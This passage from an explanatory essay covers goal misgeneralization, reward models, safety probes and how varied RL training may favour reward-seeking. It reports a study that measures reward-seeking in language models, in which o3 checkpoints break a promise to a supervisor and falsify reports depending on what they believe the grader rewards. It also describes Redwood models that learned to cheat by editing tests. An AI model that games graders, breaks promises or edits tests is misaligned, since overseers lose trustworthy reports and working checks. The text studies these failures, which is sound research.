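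These results suggest that a plot of OOD against ID reward would show a vertical band, like the one for the tumour detectors. Agents that seek the coin and agents that seek the end of the level earn the same training reward, but in the new levels the coin-seeking agents get nearly every coin and the others get little more than half. A plot of how often agents survive might still show a line, but we could not use it to tell which goal an agent had learned.

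### Reward models and safety classifiers

Developers of language models often can't write down a reward, so they train a reward model to score responses. It learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which that response gets the higher score. Researchers can therefore measure ID and OOD accuracy as they would for any classifier.

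Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so each reward model $f$ helps create its own new distribution $D'(f)$. Accuracy on the line, however, compares many models on the same $D'$. The Gaussian explanation of the line also assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier, but here the shift depends on $f$.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that response quality follows a standard normal distribution and that the reward model's score is quality plus independent noise with variance 1. The reward model then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average score of about 4.6, half from quality and half from noise. The top two scores typically differ by about 0.4, and the reward model ranks such a pair correctly only 58% of the time. Accuracy falls because these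 responses were selected for their high scores, even though the noise variance is unchanged.

Even so, accuracy may remain predictable. If the noise has half the standard deviation, the same calculation gives 85% on random pairs and about 66% at the top, so the reward model that is more accurate on random pairs is still more accurate at the top. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a reward model overvalues long answers, training can keep making answers longer, and measuring accuracy on ordinary pairs does little to reveal the problem.

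Safety classifiers are closer to the benchmarks used to measure accuracy under shift. On the toxic comments in WILDS, for example, classifiers trained in the standard way did much worse in some demographic groups than on average. In the search for reversed subsets, researchers compared hundreds of classifiers on the same task. Those with higher ID accuracy tended to do better on the new comments overall but worse on a selected subset of almost half of them, so ID accuracy is an unreliable guide for choosing a filter.

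Probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, can also lose accuracy when the data change, and this affects how we should interpret the rate at which they flag inputs. Suppose a probe flags 5% of new conversations as dangerous. If it detects 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 4% of the others, about 1% of all the new conversations are dangerous. If it detects 80% and wrongly flags none, about 6% are. To know which estimate is right, we need the probe's error rates on the new conversations, which may differ from those on the old ones.

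### How varied training can favour an unwanted goal

Placing the coin randomly worked in CoinRun because it broke the link between the right-hand end of the level and the reward. More varied training may not remove the goal of getting a high score from the grader, which is whatever process scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. No training environment can break the link between that score and the reward, because the score determines the reward.

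The grader's approval predicts reward in the same way in every environment, so invariant risk minimization would treat it as an invariant feature. The developer's intention predicts reward less reliably wherever the grader makes mistakes. Selecting for invariant features could therefore favor the unwanted goal of seeking the grader's approval.

Biologists have a formula, the Price equation, for how selection changes the frequency of a trait. In its simplest form, if $z$ is 1 for outputs that have a trait and 0 for the rest, and training gives each output a weight $w$, the frequency of the trait changes by

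$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs have a particular trait, and those outputs succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 40% of the time. Weighting outputs by success raises the trait's frequency from 10% to 14.3%, and ten such rounds raise it to about 87%. The trait can spread this way even if it is not one of the reward criteria. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A trait that was merely correlated with the quality of an action became more common, one with a negative correlation became rarer, and a trait absent from every action could not spread.

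The variety of training environments matters because some strategies work in only one environment and others work in many. Suppose that each environment's narrow trick is at first 10,000 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants, and that each round of training doubles the frequency of whatever succeeds, relative to everything else. A round in one environment reinforces the general strategy and that environment's trick equally, but not the tricks for other environments. The table shows the result of 20 rounds, divided equally between the environments.

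| Environments | Rounds that favour only the general strategy | General strategy relative to each trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 to 1 |

Each row has the same amount of training, so the difference comes entirely from variety. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Its author presents this as a hypothesis about real training.

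*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring and comparing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help test arguments like the one about variety, which so far rests on toy models.

Variety in environments favours reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but it also favours doing what the developer intended, because both strategies work across environments as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Which of the two a model learns depends on how easily it learns each one and how often the grader is wrong. In CoinRun, 2% of levels were enough to change what the agent learned. A small share of badly graded tasks might similarly favour reward-seeking, but a result from one video game can't establish how large that share would need to be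 for a language model.

### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

Researchers need a test that separates the two goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one can behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the test changes what the model believes the grader rewards.

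The team fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what different parties prefer. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$ of computer code, such as double quotation marks, and another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy of the model learned from documents with the preferences swapped. If $G$ is the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

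$$\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive value means that behaviour follows the grader's preference more than the other party's. The second party is needed because a model might otherwise infer that its users share the grader's taste and adopt the feature to please them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, cites the CoinRun agent as an earlier case of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

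Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, all the gaps should have widened. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, but results on the other two were mixed.

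In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while leaders wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
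|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87% of the time. Documents in which the leaders wanted honesty barely changed this, whereas documents in which the grader wanted honesty almost stopped it. After the grader documents, the model would have scored well on an ordinary honesty test, but only for as long as it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

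The measure was also higher, as expected, for two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the first model, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 points for the second, compared with 2 for its original version.

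These experiments measure how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about a grader, mostly in short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues infer that reward-seeking models may behave badly where no grader is present, and that broadening the training data alone won't solve the problem. Both inferences are plausible, but the study didn't directly test either. The evidence for accuracy on the line comes from thousands of separately trained models, whereas this study's trend comes from four checkpoints of one run and can't establish a relation across models.

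In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It did not reproduce the trend. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had needed many revisions to make the method reliable. Both studies compared models with more and less reinforcement learning, which doesn't isolate the effect of variety in the training environments. A direct test would train several models on different numbers of environments, with the same amount of computation for each, and compare their gaps.
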